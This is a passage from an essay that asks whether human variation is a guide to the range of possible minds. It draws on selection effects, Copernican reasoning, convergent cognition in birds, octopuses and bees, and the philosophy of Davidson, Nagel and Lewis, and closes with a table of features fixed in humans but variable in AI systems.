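The next filter is survival to birth. *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (Jarvis, Austriaco and Condic, 2020) estimates that 40–60% of embryos are lost between fertilisation and birth. Some of these losses can be inferred from the genes of living people. *Deficit of homozygosity among 1.52 million individuals* (Oddsson, Sulem and colleagues, 2023) looked for damaging gene variants that people carry in one copy but hardly ever in two. The researchers expected about 100 people to have two copies of one variant of DHCR7, a gene the body needs to make cholesterol, and found none. They found a strong shortage of this kind in 25 genes. deCODE genetics, the Icelandic company that many of the researchers work for, later found two defective copies of some of these genes in samples from lost pregnancies. It also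 estimates that new mutations in the fetus end about one pregnancy in 136.

We can only study the minds of people who survive, but it's hard to say how much of the variation this excludes is mental. Many embryos die before they have a working brain. A gene variant that would have produced an unusual mind might also stop the heart from forming, so we would never observe that mind in a human. An AI system with a similar design wouldn't need a heart. But people can survive a lot of genetic damage. Among the 1.3 million people whose individual data Oddsson and colleagues could examine, 5.4% had a gene in which both copies were probably disabled. Their study and earlier ones have together identified 4,785 genes for which at least one living person has no working copy.

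Psychologists also learn most from people who can follow instructions and answer questions, so they know less about infants, people with severe dementia, people who have never learned to speak or sign, and the silent right hemispheres of split-brain patients. This narrows the record, probably by leaving out some of the minds least like the researchers' own. Relying on what people say can also hide differences between them, because two people with different experiences may describe them in the same words. Language models can follow instructions and answer questions very easily, whatever they are like inside.

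The choice of whom to study also affects how much variation researchers see. Psychology's reliance on students from a few rich countries narrows the range. Medical case reports exaggerate it, because doctors write up the patients who surprise them, like the French civil servant. Illness can also keep people out of studies, and Oddsson and colleagues list this among the possible reasons why a genotype seems to be missing. Their participants all came from six northern European countries. Researchers can correct much of this by recruiting different people, but they can't recruit minds that evolution never produced.

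The last filter is that somebody has to exist to ask the question. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) explain its effect with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. If somebody draws one ball and tells you it is white, you have some reason to think that white balls are common. But if you were asleep while they drew ball after ball, and they woke you only when a white one came up, you were certain to see white as long as the urn contained any white balls, so you learn almost nothing about how many there are.

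Balbi and Lingam write about the origin of life, where the problem is that observers can arise only on planets where life has started. They calculated the lowest probability of life starting on a habitable planet that is compatible, at 95% confidence, with its having started on Earth. For a galaxy with ten thousand habitable planets, this lower bound is about 5% under optimistic starting assumptions, 1 in 18,000 under neutral ones, and 4 in a quadrillion under pessimistic ones. The last figure is barely above the minimum that the calculation allowed. The single case of Earth does very little to bring optimists' and pessimists' estimates closer.

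The same filter affects what people can learn from the date when life began. Spiegel and Turner (2011) point out in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* that life's early appearance is weaker evidence that life starts easily than it seems, because creatures able to wonder about this took nearly four billion years to evolve. If life had begun late on a planet of the same age, nobody there would be wondering yet. Allowing for this, Spiegel and Turner found that the early start favours a high rate of life arising over a very low one by a factor of 15 under optimistic assumptions about the timing, and by only 1.1 under conservative ones.

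The filter biases our sample of minds for some features but not others. Asking what other minds are like probably takes curiosity, a good memory and some way of sharing ideas. Any species that asks must have whatever the question requires, even if only one family of minds in a trillion has it. Human colour vision probably has little to do with asking, so the filter gives no reason to think it unusual.

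### Are humans typical?

One could still argue that humans should count as typical until someone shows otherwise. Astronomers have done well by assuming the Copernican principle, that Earth has no special place in the universe.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply the Copernican principle to minds. They call a being behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue complex goals and can communicate and cooperate in complex ways. They assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They argue that we would be astonishingly lucky if humans were the only conscious ones, and that without evidence for such luck, we should assume the others are conscious too.

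If a fraction *f* of sophisticated species are conscious, one picked at random has probability *f* of being conscious. If we treat humans as a random pick, human consciousness is 1,000 times as likely if all sophisticated species are conscious as it is if only one in a thousand is, so it favours the first theory by that factor.

But this argument works only if a species without consciousness could have been the one picked. If only conscious beings can be observers, we are in the same position as the sleeper with the white ball. Schwitzgebel and Pober recognise this and suggest defining an observer by behaviour. That seems reasonable, since beings with no inner experience could presumably still build telescopes and publish papers, but the argument depends on choosing that definition.

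Physicists have had a similar dispute over whether we should treat ourselves as a random pick at all. Hartle and Srednicki argue that no such selection took place. They imagine a theory that predicts a huge population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, and say it would be absurd to reject it without looking at Jupiter, just because it makes humans a minority in the solar system. *Typicality Defended* (2007) accepts that there was no physical selection but argues that we can still calculate as if there had been. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) adds that scientists assume they are typical observers whenever they interpret an experiment, and that science has been successful.

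*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) suggests a more direct test, which involves listing some facts about yourself and comparing them with the world's population. Most people will find that they are fairly typical. This is good evidence that they are typical humans, with an unremarkable *e*, but it is no evidence about *a*, so the paper has to rely on a thought experiment to extend the conclusion to observers on other worlds.

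A typical individual can belong to an atypical group. *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (2015) makes this point about planets. Suppose there are ten families of minds, one with nine billion members and nine with a million each. A mind picked at random will almost certainly come from the large family, although nine of the ten families are small. If family size is correlated with other features, such as sociability, that mind will be a poor guide to the other families.

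Even if we accept the Copernican argument in full, it doesn't show how varied minds are. Schwitzgebel and Pober's claim is about consciousness, which they treat as special in a way that most features are not. They warn that if we applied Copernican reasoning to every feature, we would have to wonder why so few boulders have ten fingers. They also say that a Copernican shouldn't expect alien intelligence to look too much like ours. They don't extend their default assumption of consciousness to language models, because engineers designed those systems to imitate human behaviour for a human audience.

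Suppose we went further than they do and treated humanity as a random pick from all families, for every feature. Humans would then probably lie in the middle 95% of families. That range is about 4 points wide in the narrow universe described above and about 4,000 points wide in the wide one. We would therefore know roughly where the middle is, but not how far the other families extend from it.

### What would a second case add?

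Human variation can be read as a lower bound on the range of possible minds, as a representative sample of that range, or as no guide to it at all. The lower-bound reading holds because every human mind is a possible mind, whatever filters it passed through. Filters that narrow the record make the bound too low, but not wrong. The representative-sample reading requires humans to vary as much as families of minds do, which nothing about humans can show, though it could still be right for particular features. The no-guide reading goes too far, because the lower bound rules out some claims about what all minds must be like, and human data are an excellent guide to other humans.

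If we had a second family of minds, we could make a first estimate of how much families differ. For the origin of life, Spiegel and Turner conclude that a single independent case would be much stronger evidence than anything we can learn from when life began on Earth. *Origins of Life* (2017) makes the same point and notes that all known life descends from one common ancestor, so it is a single sample however many species it contains.

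The first estimate would be very rough, though. Suppose humans average 100 on some feature and a second, unrelated family averages 160. If family offsets follow a bell curve, the best estimate of their standard deviation is about 42, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 1,350. That would rule out the narrow universe but not the wide one. With ten unrelated families, the interval would run from about 30% below the estimate to 80% above it. We would therefore learn far more about the spread between families by measuring a few more of them than by measuring billions more people.

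The new cases would have to be independent of us, at least in the feature we want to compare. Animals share ancestors with humans, so they count as independent only in abilities that evolved separately. Language models have no biological ancestors, but they learned from human writing. If one scores close to 100, it may have picked up the human offset from that writing, so we should not count it as a second family that independently agrees with ours.

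## Do minds that evolved separately turn out alike?

Animals whose ancestors separated from ours long ago are the closest thing in nature to a second family of minds. Birds and bats both have wings, but their last common ancestor had none. Biologists call this separate evolution of similar solutions convergence. If minds converge as wings do, humans could be a fair guide even to minds barely related to ours.

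| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 86 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 6 million years ago | about 28 billion |
| Raven | about 320 million years ago | about 2 billion |
| Octopus | about 550 million years ago | about 500 million |
| Honeybee | about 550 million years ago | about 1 million |

Octopuses and bees have the same date because they are on the same side of that split, so they aren't quite two separate cases.

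### Apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave one set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Some tests were about objects, such as keeping track of food under one of three cups, and others were about people, such as working out what somebody is trying to do. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) reports that the children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the tests about objects, but the children did much better on the tests about people. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, and not just more general intelligence.

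A later analysis of the same data found a separate spatial ability but not a separate social one. The social tests also favoured the children because the tester was human. And where apes and children do equally well, they may have inherited the same ability from a common ancestor, so the result is weak evidence for convergence.

### Crows and parrots

Birds have no neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of the brain that mammals use for much of their perception and planning. The bird forebrain regions that do similar work look like unlayered balls of neurons. Anatomists once took this as a sign that birds act mostly by reflex, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Birds also have nothing comparable to the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that surgeons cut in split-brain patients, according to *Dopamine modulation of learning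 and memory in the prefrontal cortex*.

Parrots and songbirds (which include crows and ravens) have small brains densely packed with neurons, about twice as many as in primate brains of the same mass. *Bird brains* attributes this density to flight, because every extra gram takes energy to carry.

Pika and her colleagues gave a version of Herrmann's tests to eight hand-raised ravens, which answered by pointing or pecking with their beaks. In one test, a raven had to choose between food at the end of an intact strip of cloth and food on a strip with a gap in it. The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities and reading the experimenter's intentions. They were slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse at spatial tasks. They did as well at four months old as at sixteen months.

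The poor spatial scores are odd, because ravens hide food and find it again. Pika's team suggests that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor. With only eight birds, the study could also have missed real differences between ravens and apes. When other researchers gave similar tests to four species of parrot, the parrots mostly performed at chance, although a grey parrot called Alex had learned to count and identify objects. The two people who tested the ravens had also raised them, so the tests may partly measure how comfortable an animal is with its tester.

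*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* describes another worry, that researchers have often tested each species on its own speciality, such as tool use in New Caledonian crows and food hiding in scrub jays. Combining the results can make it seem as if one very clever bird had all these abilities.

Evidence from the brain strengthens the case for convergence. *“Prefrontal” Neuronal Foundations of Visual Asymmetries in Pigeons* reviews recordings from an area at the back of the bird forebrain. When a bird holds something in memory, follows an abstract rule or judges a number, neurons there respond like those in a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

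Birds evidently build such circuits in their own way. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Fernando García-Moreno's team traced when and where neurons form in chicken, gecko and mouse embryos. The adult circuits were alike, but their neurons formed at different times and in different regions. A companion study compared the cells themselves. Birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which quieten other neurons) that all vertebrates share, but most of their excitatory neurons evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba, who worked on that study, told Quanta that different cell types can form the same circuits.

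A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. So birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits separately but with some of the same genetic tools.

### Octopuses

About three-fifths of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and only 45 to 50 million are in its central brain. Sidney Carls-Diamante, a philosopher, reports in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* that only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the arms and the large lobes behind the eyes. That is one fibre for about every 17,000 neurons, while the human corpus callosum has one for every 350 neurons in the brain. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of connection. But if a narrow connection is a reason to doubt that a split-brain patient has one mind, it is also a reason to doubt that an octopus does.

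An octopus's brain chooses an action, and its arms work out the details. In 2001, Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerves between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm. It extended almost as an intact arm does. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, add that the areas of the octopus brain that control movement have no map of the body like the one in mammals.

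This design seems to affect what octopuses can learn. Around 1960, Martin Wells found that they could learn to tell a rough cylinder from a smooth one by touch, but not a heavy one from a light one. Their arms adjust to the weight of whatever they hold, but that information apparently doesn't reach the parts of the brain that learn. Vision can make up for some of this. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could learn to guide a single arm by sight through a clear maze to a marked compartment.

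Octopuses have also converged with people on a way to move something precisely from one place to another. An octopus's arm can bend anywhere, but each time the animal brings food to its mouth, it stiffens the arm into segments with temporary joints, much like a human upper arm and forearm. Sumbre's team found that waves of muscle activity start at both ends of the arm and that the "elbow" forms where they meet.

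It is harder to say whether octopus brains as a whole have converged with ours. Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018) note in *Cephalopod Brains* that nobody has established how far octopus and vertebrate brains correspond, if at all, though researchers often treat them as a classic case of convergence.

### Bees

An octopus has about 500 times as many neurons as a bee. Insects do much of their learning in a pair of structures called mushroom bodies, which have no layers like those of the neocortex.

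In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee that saw blue at the entrance found sugar in the blue arm, and a bee that saw yellow found it in the yellow arm. The researchers then replaced the colours with striped patterns. The bees had never found sugar by choosing a pattern, but they tended to choose the one that matched the pattern at the entrance. They had learned something like the idea of "same". Other bees learned to choose the arm that differed from the entrance.

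Bees can also improve on what they see others do. In 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to move a ball to a target for sugar water. Untrained bees then watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one the researchers hadn't glued down. When the untrained bees had their turn, with all the balls loose, they usually moved the nearest one, even if it was a different colour, so they weren't just copying the movement.

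Insects that are good at one mental task aren't necessarily good at others. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) describes *Heliconius* butterflies, which have unusually large mushroom bodies and probably use landmarks to find their way between flowers. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies but are no better at learning about smells. A species could therefore have excellent memory for one sense and ordinary memory for another, which a single memory score would hide.

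### Would any intelligence have to think like us?

The animals above converged in some respects, but no one has shown that they had to. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could talk to intelligent aliens because they would have to think in some of the same ways we do. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, such as building a spaceship.

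Minsky's first argument is that every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it has to use them economically. A scene with 50 features, each present or absent, has about a quadrillion possible combinations (2<sup>50</sup>). A mind that treated each whole scene as a single thing would hardly ever meet the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects solves this, because the same object turns up in many scenes. He thinks aliens would also need goals, to manage their time, and ideas of cause, to predict what their actions will do.

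The second argument, which he calls sparseness, is that simple ideas are few and have no close alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that follow a short list of rules, and examined the first few thousand. Most stopped, erased their input or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. A mind that tries simple processes first should therefore discover counting early, and in the same form as other minds do.

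Minsky also tried to imagine a different arithmetic. If we leave out the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to equal something else, say 5. But then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9. After fixing all the consequences, we have ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed.

Minsky gives a good argument that anyone who counts exactly will count as we do, but a weaker one that every mind will count, since what is simple for a Turing machine needn't be simple for a brain. The Pirahã plan hunts and raise children without exact numbers. Minsky could reply that people can live this way but would need arithmetic to build a spaceship.

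Many animals, like people, can estimate quantities. Ravens can choose the larger of two piles of food, and even bees seem to have some sense of number. In 2018, Scarlett Howard and colleagues trained honeybees to choose the card with fewer shapes, and the bees then treated a blank card as having fewer than one. But other researchers later showed that bees can solve such problems by using visual cues that usually go along with number, such as the amount of edge in the picture, so two animals can give the same answers without having the same idea of number.

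Minsky admits that his arguments are "very weak", and that sparseness must fail at some point because complicated things can vary in many ways. He also thinks his arguments may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, while it is still concerned with survival and control of its surroundings. Even if he is right about arithmetic, objects and goals, we could talk to an alien about prime numbers and trade with no idea what it enjoyed or why, because having goals doesn't determine what the goals are.

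### How independent are these cases?

Barton and Barrett accept that distant species have evolved similar behaviour, but they object to the idea that these species have evolved the same mental abilities. They expect the processes behind the behaviour to differ, because each nervous system evolved to control a particular body. For example, Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues showed monkeys a conjuring trick in which a person pretends to take food from one hand with the other. Monkeys with opposable thumbs usually fell for it, but marmosets, which don't have them, hardly ever did, presumably because their own hands gave them no reason to expect a thumb to grasp anything.

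Psychologists mostly look for human abilities in animals, so they are more likely to find similarities than abilities that humans lack. For example, researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but they don't measure people against crows. Tests that suit a species badly have the opposite effect, because they hide real similarities. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Shared ancestry is a further problem. An octopus's brain is laid out very differently from ours, but it is also made of neurons, which use many of the same chemicals to communicate. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans probably already had neurons. All these animals also live on one planet, where they have to find food, avoid predators and deal with solid objects that stay where they are. If a crow and an ape solve a problem in the same way, the cause could be the problem itself, or the neurons or genes they both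 inherited. The neurobiologist Maria Tosches told Quanta that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates", and called the rest of the animal kingdom "a wild west".

Organisms without neurons make a better test of whether a shared problem alone is enough to produce similar solutions. A slime mould, a single giant cell, can find a short route through a maze to food. It spreads through the passages as a network of tubes, and those that carry more fluid grow thicker while the others shrink. But Solé and colleagues point out that the maze's walls help produce this result by limiting where the mould can grow. The mould and a person can converge on the same answer, but there is no reason to think the mould has anything like a person's idea of a route.

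### Clusters and empty regions

Solé and colleagues compare such different systems using three maps, which they call cognition spaces, each with three axes. The first map covers "basal" cognition, meaning cognition without neurons. It places bacteria, slime moulds and small living robots made from animal cells by the complexity of their spatial structure, their computation and their development. The second places animals, robots and AI systems by computational complexity, interaction with others, and agency. The third covers combinations of humans and AI. The paper lists different axes for this map in the text than in a caption, which suggests that the choice of axes is still open.

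On the second map, ants and other social insects combine simple individuals with dense interaction, and honeybees have somewhat more individual ability. Artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency, with a large gap between them and animals. Agency here means how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. In the paper's notation it is

*A* = |∂*J*/∂*π*|

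where *π* is the system's policy for choosing actions and *J* is how far it can expect to stay from breakdown over some period. If an animal that looks for water has a 90% chance of surviving the week and one that doesn't has a 10% chance, the choice matters a lot. A chatbot's stored copies survive whether it answers well or badly, so its agency is close to zero.

The gap therefore depends partly on how agency is defined. A program could carry out a year-long plan and still have almost no agency in this sense if somebody else kept its computer running. The map would look different if it had an axis for the length of a system's plans.

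The paper attributes such gaps to evolutionary history, physical constraints or the limits of engineering. Engineers can fill some of them quickly. On the third map, the region of rich conversation between people and complex AI was nearly empty until language models arrived, so no law of nature had kept it empty.

Solé and colleagues place systems by judgement, and they say that in the basal map "the space is not metric", meaning that it has no true distances. Suppose a bacterium, a slime mould and a miniature organ grown in a laboratory are at 1, 2 and 3 on some axis. Moving them to 1, 2 and 50 keeps the same order but opens a huge gap, and the method gives no reason to prefer either placement. In their discussion, they describe their other spaces as non-metric too. The maps can show which combinations of high and low values are known to occur, but they can't show whether humans occupy a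 small part of the space.

### How much convergence would be enough?

Human variation would be a fair guide if a mind from another family usually fell within the human range. The table shows how often this would happen if families have different averages, as in the earlier model. We define the human range as the middle 95% of people, and assume bell curves with the same spread within every family.

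| Spread between families compared with spread among people | Chance that a mind from another family is in the human range |
|---|---|
| a tenth as large | 95% |
| half as large | 89% |
| equal | 74% |
| 3 times as large | 35% |
| 10 times as large | 11% |

So convergence doesn't have to be perfect. If families differ from one another about as much as people do, humans are a decent guide to any single feature but a much worse guide to whole minds. With 20 unrelated features, a mind from another family would on average be in the human range for 15 of them. It would have only a 0.3% chance of being in range for all 20, compared with 36% for a person.

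For most features, nobody can say which row of the table is right, because few tests give comparable scores for people, ravens, octopuses and bees. The animal evidence suggests that the right row differs from feature to feature. Judging quantities may belong near the top, since even distant relatives do it in roughly similar ways. The degree of connection between the parts of a mind probably belongs much lower, because an octopus's arms are more independent than any part of a healthy person.

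Human variation can be a guide to AI only if the causes of convergence also apply to AI. AI does have limited time and memory, and it is subject to the same structure of arithmetic, but it doesn't have a body that can starve or genes inherited from a common ancestor. Crows and apes share all of these causes, and for most of their similarities, nobody has worked out which cause is responsible.

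## Is there a limit to how alien a mind could be?

Minsky expected aliens to think as we do because they would face the same problems. Some philosophical arguments suggest another limit, which doesn't depend on evolution or engineering: anything too unlike us might not count as a mind. We don't have to search the universe to know that no triangle has four sides, because the definition rules it out. If the concept of a mind works in the same way, minds that are too alien are impossible by definition.

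Such a limit would restrict what we can call a "mind", not what can exist. Engineers could still build a machine that didn't qualify as a mind but could run a factory.

### Interpreting a stranger

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Donald Davidson (1974) argued against the idea that different people or creatures could have entirely different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for making sense of experience. He assumed that languages express schemes, and that two languages express the same scheme if someone could translate one into the other. The question is then whether there could be a language we could never translate at all.

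To find out what a stranger's sentences mean, you need to know what the stranger believes, and vice versa. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the rear one stands.) Your companion may have mistaken the boat, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. In choosing it, you assume that your companion's belief is true and adjust the meaning of the word to fit.

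With a complete stranger, you have to do this for nearly every sentence. Davidson calls the policy charity, but says we have no choice about it. If we want to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters". Until we have matched most of their sentences to things that are true, we don't know what they are saying, so we can't find any mistakes. Davidson concludes that we could never have good grounds for deciding that somebody's concepts or beliefs were fundamentally unlike ours.

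Davidson thinks that if it makes no sense to call schemes different, it makes no sense to call them the same either, so he is not arguing that all speakers share one scheme.

Agreement on most matters also leaves room for large differences. Suppose you and an alien have opinions on the same 10,000 questions and agree on 9,900 of them, such as whether rocks are hard and whether fire burns. The other 100 could include every question about what is worth doing, in which case the alien could still be terrifying.

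The argument also applies only to creatures with language. Davidson thinks that a person can't lose language and keep the ability to think, and he later argued that animals without language have no beliefs. If he is right, Pika's ravens had no belief about which strip of cloth would bring them food, which is hard to accept.

### Recognising a mind and being one

One objection is that this limits which minds we can recognise, not which minds can exist. Sounds too high for human ears still exist, and there might similarly be beings whose conversation we would always take for noise.

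Davidson accepts that an activity we can't interpret isn't speech. But he rejects one quick argument for this, which is that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is equally good evidence that it isn't speech, because it simply defines a language as whatever we can translate.

Davidson's own reply is that the objector hasn't described a real possibility. An alien scheme would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. To make sense of that, we need to understand what "true" means for sentences we can't translate. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed testing theories of truth by whether they produce a statement like this for every sentence of a language: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the German sentence into a language we know. Davidson thinks Tarski's test captures our best understanding of truth, and concludes that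 we can't understand truth independently of translation.

This seems to prove too little. Once we can translate a sentence, we can use Tarski's test to state the conditions under which it is true. But the test doesn't show that a sentence nobody here can translate is neither true nor false.

Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we couldn't translate Plutonian. He replies that if a Saturnian seemed to say it was translating Plutonian, we would wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. But if our translations of Saturnian had worked for years in trade and science, we would need a special reason to distrust them on this one subject.

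Davidson argues that points of view can differ only if we can plot them on common coordinates, and that having common coordinates means they aren't completely incomparable. If he is right, mind space could have an axis for how foreign a mind's concepts are, but that axis couldn't extend to "completely foreign". We could still plot minds by memory or number of neurons, since that doesn't require translating anything.

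### What it is like to be a bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel holds nearly the opposite view. He calls a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. Most bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes. He argues that no human sense works like this, so we have no reason to think that echolocation feels like anything we know. Imagining that you have webbed arms and hang upside down in an attic all day only tells you what it would be like for you to behave like a bat.

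Nagel concludes that some facts may be permanently beyond human concepts. He asks anyone who doubts this to imagine Martians trying to work out what it is like to be human. Their minds might make this impossible. But if they decided that there was nothing definite to know, we could tell that they were wrong, because we know what it is like to be us.

The same reasoning is a good answer to Davidson, who doubted that something could be a mind if we couldn't recognise it as one. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel replied to him by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could talk but never understand general relativity. They would be wrong to conclude that nobody could have thoughts they couldn't grasp, and we may be in the same position with respect to some other kind of mind.

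A nine-year-old understands much of what adults say, though, so this example shows only that part of a mind could be beyond our understanding. Davidson allows that translation can fail in places where it mostly succeeds. Together, their arguments make it doubtful that a mind with beliefs could be alien to us in every respect, but they give no reason to think the part we couldn't understand would be small. That part could include the internal distinctions without human counterparts that Pierucci and colleagues consider in AI systems.

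Nagel treats understanding another's experience as a matter of degree. A sighted and hearing person can't fully grasp the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth, and presumably vice versa. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and knowing what that is like might help someone roughly imagine a bat's sonar. Nagel also hopes for an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who can't have them. It might convey the structure of seeing to a person blind from birth, although it would always leave something out.

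The philosopher David Lewis denied that there are any hidden facts here. People who have never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, don't know what it tastes like, and science lessons can't teach them. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) argued that they lack abilities, not information. They can't recognise the taste, imagine it, or use their imagination to predict whether they would want more Vegemite ice cream. Lewis compared them to a machine that can store a full description of a pattern but can recognise the pattern only after being shown an example.

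Nagel and Lewis therefore disagree about whether a complete physical description of a bat would leave anything out. If Lewis is right, we could in principle place the bat correctly on the map without being able to imagine its life. If Nagel is right, the map may need axes that humans can't understand.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

In a 1980 essay, "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis described two ways a creature's pain could differ from ours. A madman has the same brain state as other people in pain, but its causes and effects are unusual. Exercise brings it on, and it makes him concentrate instead of wanting it to stop (Closer to Truth, *Lewis's Analytic Functionalism and Causal Role Identity Theory*). A Martian groans and pulls away when hurt, as we do, but has hydraulics instead of neurons. His pain consists of cavities inflating in his feet (Alward 2004, *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian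 Pain*).

Lewis thought that the madman and the Martian are both in pain, but simple theories of pain allow only one of them to be. If pain is a particular brain state, the Martian can't have it, and if pain is whatever state has the usual causes and effects (a view called functionalism), the madman doesn't have it.

Lewis's solution is that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the "appropriate population". For the madman, that population is humanity, and for the Martian it is other Martians. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, lists Lewis's four criteria for choosing a population and applies them:

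| Creature and population | Includes us | Includes the creature | Creature is typical of it | Is a natural kind, such as a species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person, humans | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Madman, humans | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Martian, Martians | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Mad Martian, Martians | no | yes | no | yes |

Schwitzgebel thinks what the last row describes is enough for pain, since a mad Martian also seems possible. Alward argues that the criteria don't settle the case, because three different populations could equally well count as the mad Martian's.

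Lewis's (1983) *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* extends the account to beliefs and desires, and defends it by analogy with a pocket calculator. In one mass-produced model, a certain hardware state means that a register contains a particular number. If the same state plays a different role in one faulty calculator, we still say that its register contains that number, because that is what the state means in calculators of its kind.

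Whether a creature is in pain seems to depend on the creature, not on its neighbours. Schwitzgebel imagines a madman in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but of hunger in him and a few others. If the state counts as pain because of its role in most of the population, he could get relief by killing everyone except those few. His pain would turn into hunger although nothing inside him had changed. A commenter on the post replied that the dead could still count as part of the population, just as a prototype car without seat belts is an unusual example of its model even if the factory never makes another. Schwitzgebel answered that a creature's pain would then depend on history that may have left no trace in it.

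Lewis admitted that the account is a compromise. He wanted to allow for exceptions like the madman, and accepted that this made individuals' mental states depend partly on other members of their kind.

### A mind with no population

Lewis thought we should interpret a unique being on its own. It could then differ from us as the Martian does, by being made of something else. It would have much less room to differ as the madman does, because there would be no normal members of its kind for it to differ from. It could be an exception only to its own past, or to how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

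A new AI system might belong to too many populations instead of none. Suppose that damage causes an internal state in thousands of copies of a system, and that this state makes them try to escape the damage. The developer then retrains one copy so that easy tasks cause the state and the state makes the copy concentrate. The copy has mad pain if it is an odd member of the old population, but no pain if it is the first of a new kind. Lewis accepted that such cases can arise, and that a creature's mental states are indeterminate to the extent that different choices of population give conflicting answers.

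Lewis even allowed that people might turn out to differ so much in their hardware that each person was effectively a separate kind. The evidence in earlier sections suggests otherwise. People share one inherited design, and Kliemann's patients still had the usual seven brain networks with half of the cortex missing or disconnected.

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, limits how alien a mind could be, but only in the roles its states play. He takes the meanings of words like "pain" and "belief" from folk psychology, the everyday understanding of what mental states do. A state can deserve one of these names if it comes near enough to the matching role, whether it consists of neural activity or a huge assembly of beer cans. If nothing in a creature comes near enough, the name doesn't apply. Lewis thinks the boundary is vague, and that folk psychology might well apply to aliens whose bodies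 are nothing like ours.

This looks more like a limit on our vocabulary than on what minds there could be. A creature might have states that guide its behaviour in complicated ways but match none of our words. We could give them new names, much as one of Schwitzgebel's commenters suggested calling the Martian's state "quain". Such a creature would have a mind on Yampolskiy's definition, which counts any program that would show intelligence in a suitable body.

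### Lower bound, sample or no guide?

On all three accounts, human variation sets a lower bound on the range of possible minds, since none of them denies that people have minds. Davidson would add something like an upper bound, though only for concepts and beliefs. Lewis's distinction also shows that the lower bound is informative about the role of pain, which varies among people. After certain brain injuries, some people say that they feel pain but don't mind it, which is a step towards Lewis's madman. But nobody has hydraulic pain, so we can't learn from human variation how many materials could support a mind.

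Davidson's argument implies that any speaker we can understand must agree with us about most things. It doesn't show that speakers elsewhere vary as much as people do, or in the same ways, so it doesn't establish that humans are a representative sample, even for beliefs. And if uninterpretable minds can exist after all, our records would leave them out, another selection effect that would make minds in general look more human than they are. Lewis's account guarantees a similar resemblance. If we discovered that pain makes most creatures on some planet avoid injury, that would partly reflect our definition of pain.

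Nagel comes closest to the view that human minds are no guide to alien ones, but he applies it only to experience and allows for partial understanding. The more a creature differs from us, the less we can learn about its inner life from our own experience. Nagel thinks we can form only a rough idea of what bats experience, even though bats, like us, are mammals with brains made of neurons.

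## Which features are fixed in all humans but variable in AI systems?

Psychologists often find out what a mental feature does by comparing people who have more of it with people who have less. They can't do this for a feature that is the same in everybody. For example, no two people have ever had identical memories up to last Tuesday and separate lives since then, so no study of people could show what such a pair would be like. Human variation therefore sets a lower bound close to zero on the range of these features in possible minds, and engineers have already built AI systems that vary more than this in several of them.

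| Feature | Humans | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material held in mind at once | about three or four chunks | about 200,000 to 1,050,000 tokens in widely used language models |
| Signalling speed | neurons fire up to a few hundred times a second | chips tick billions of times a second |
| Learning during use | constant and automatic | usually none, apart from notes and the current text |
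| Simultaneous copies | one | at least 10,000 on a single problem |
| Pausing | about half an hour, during some operations | any length of time |
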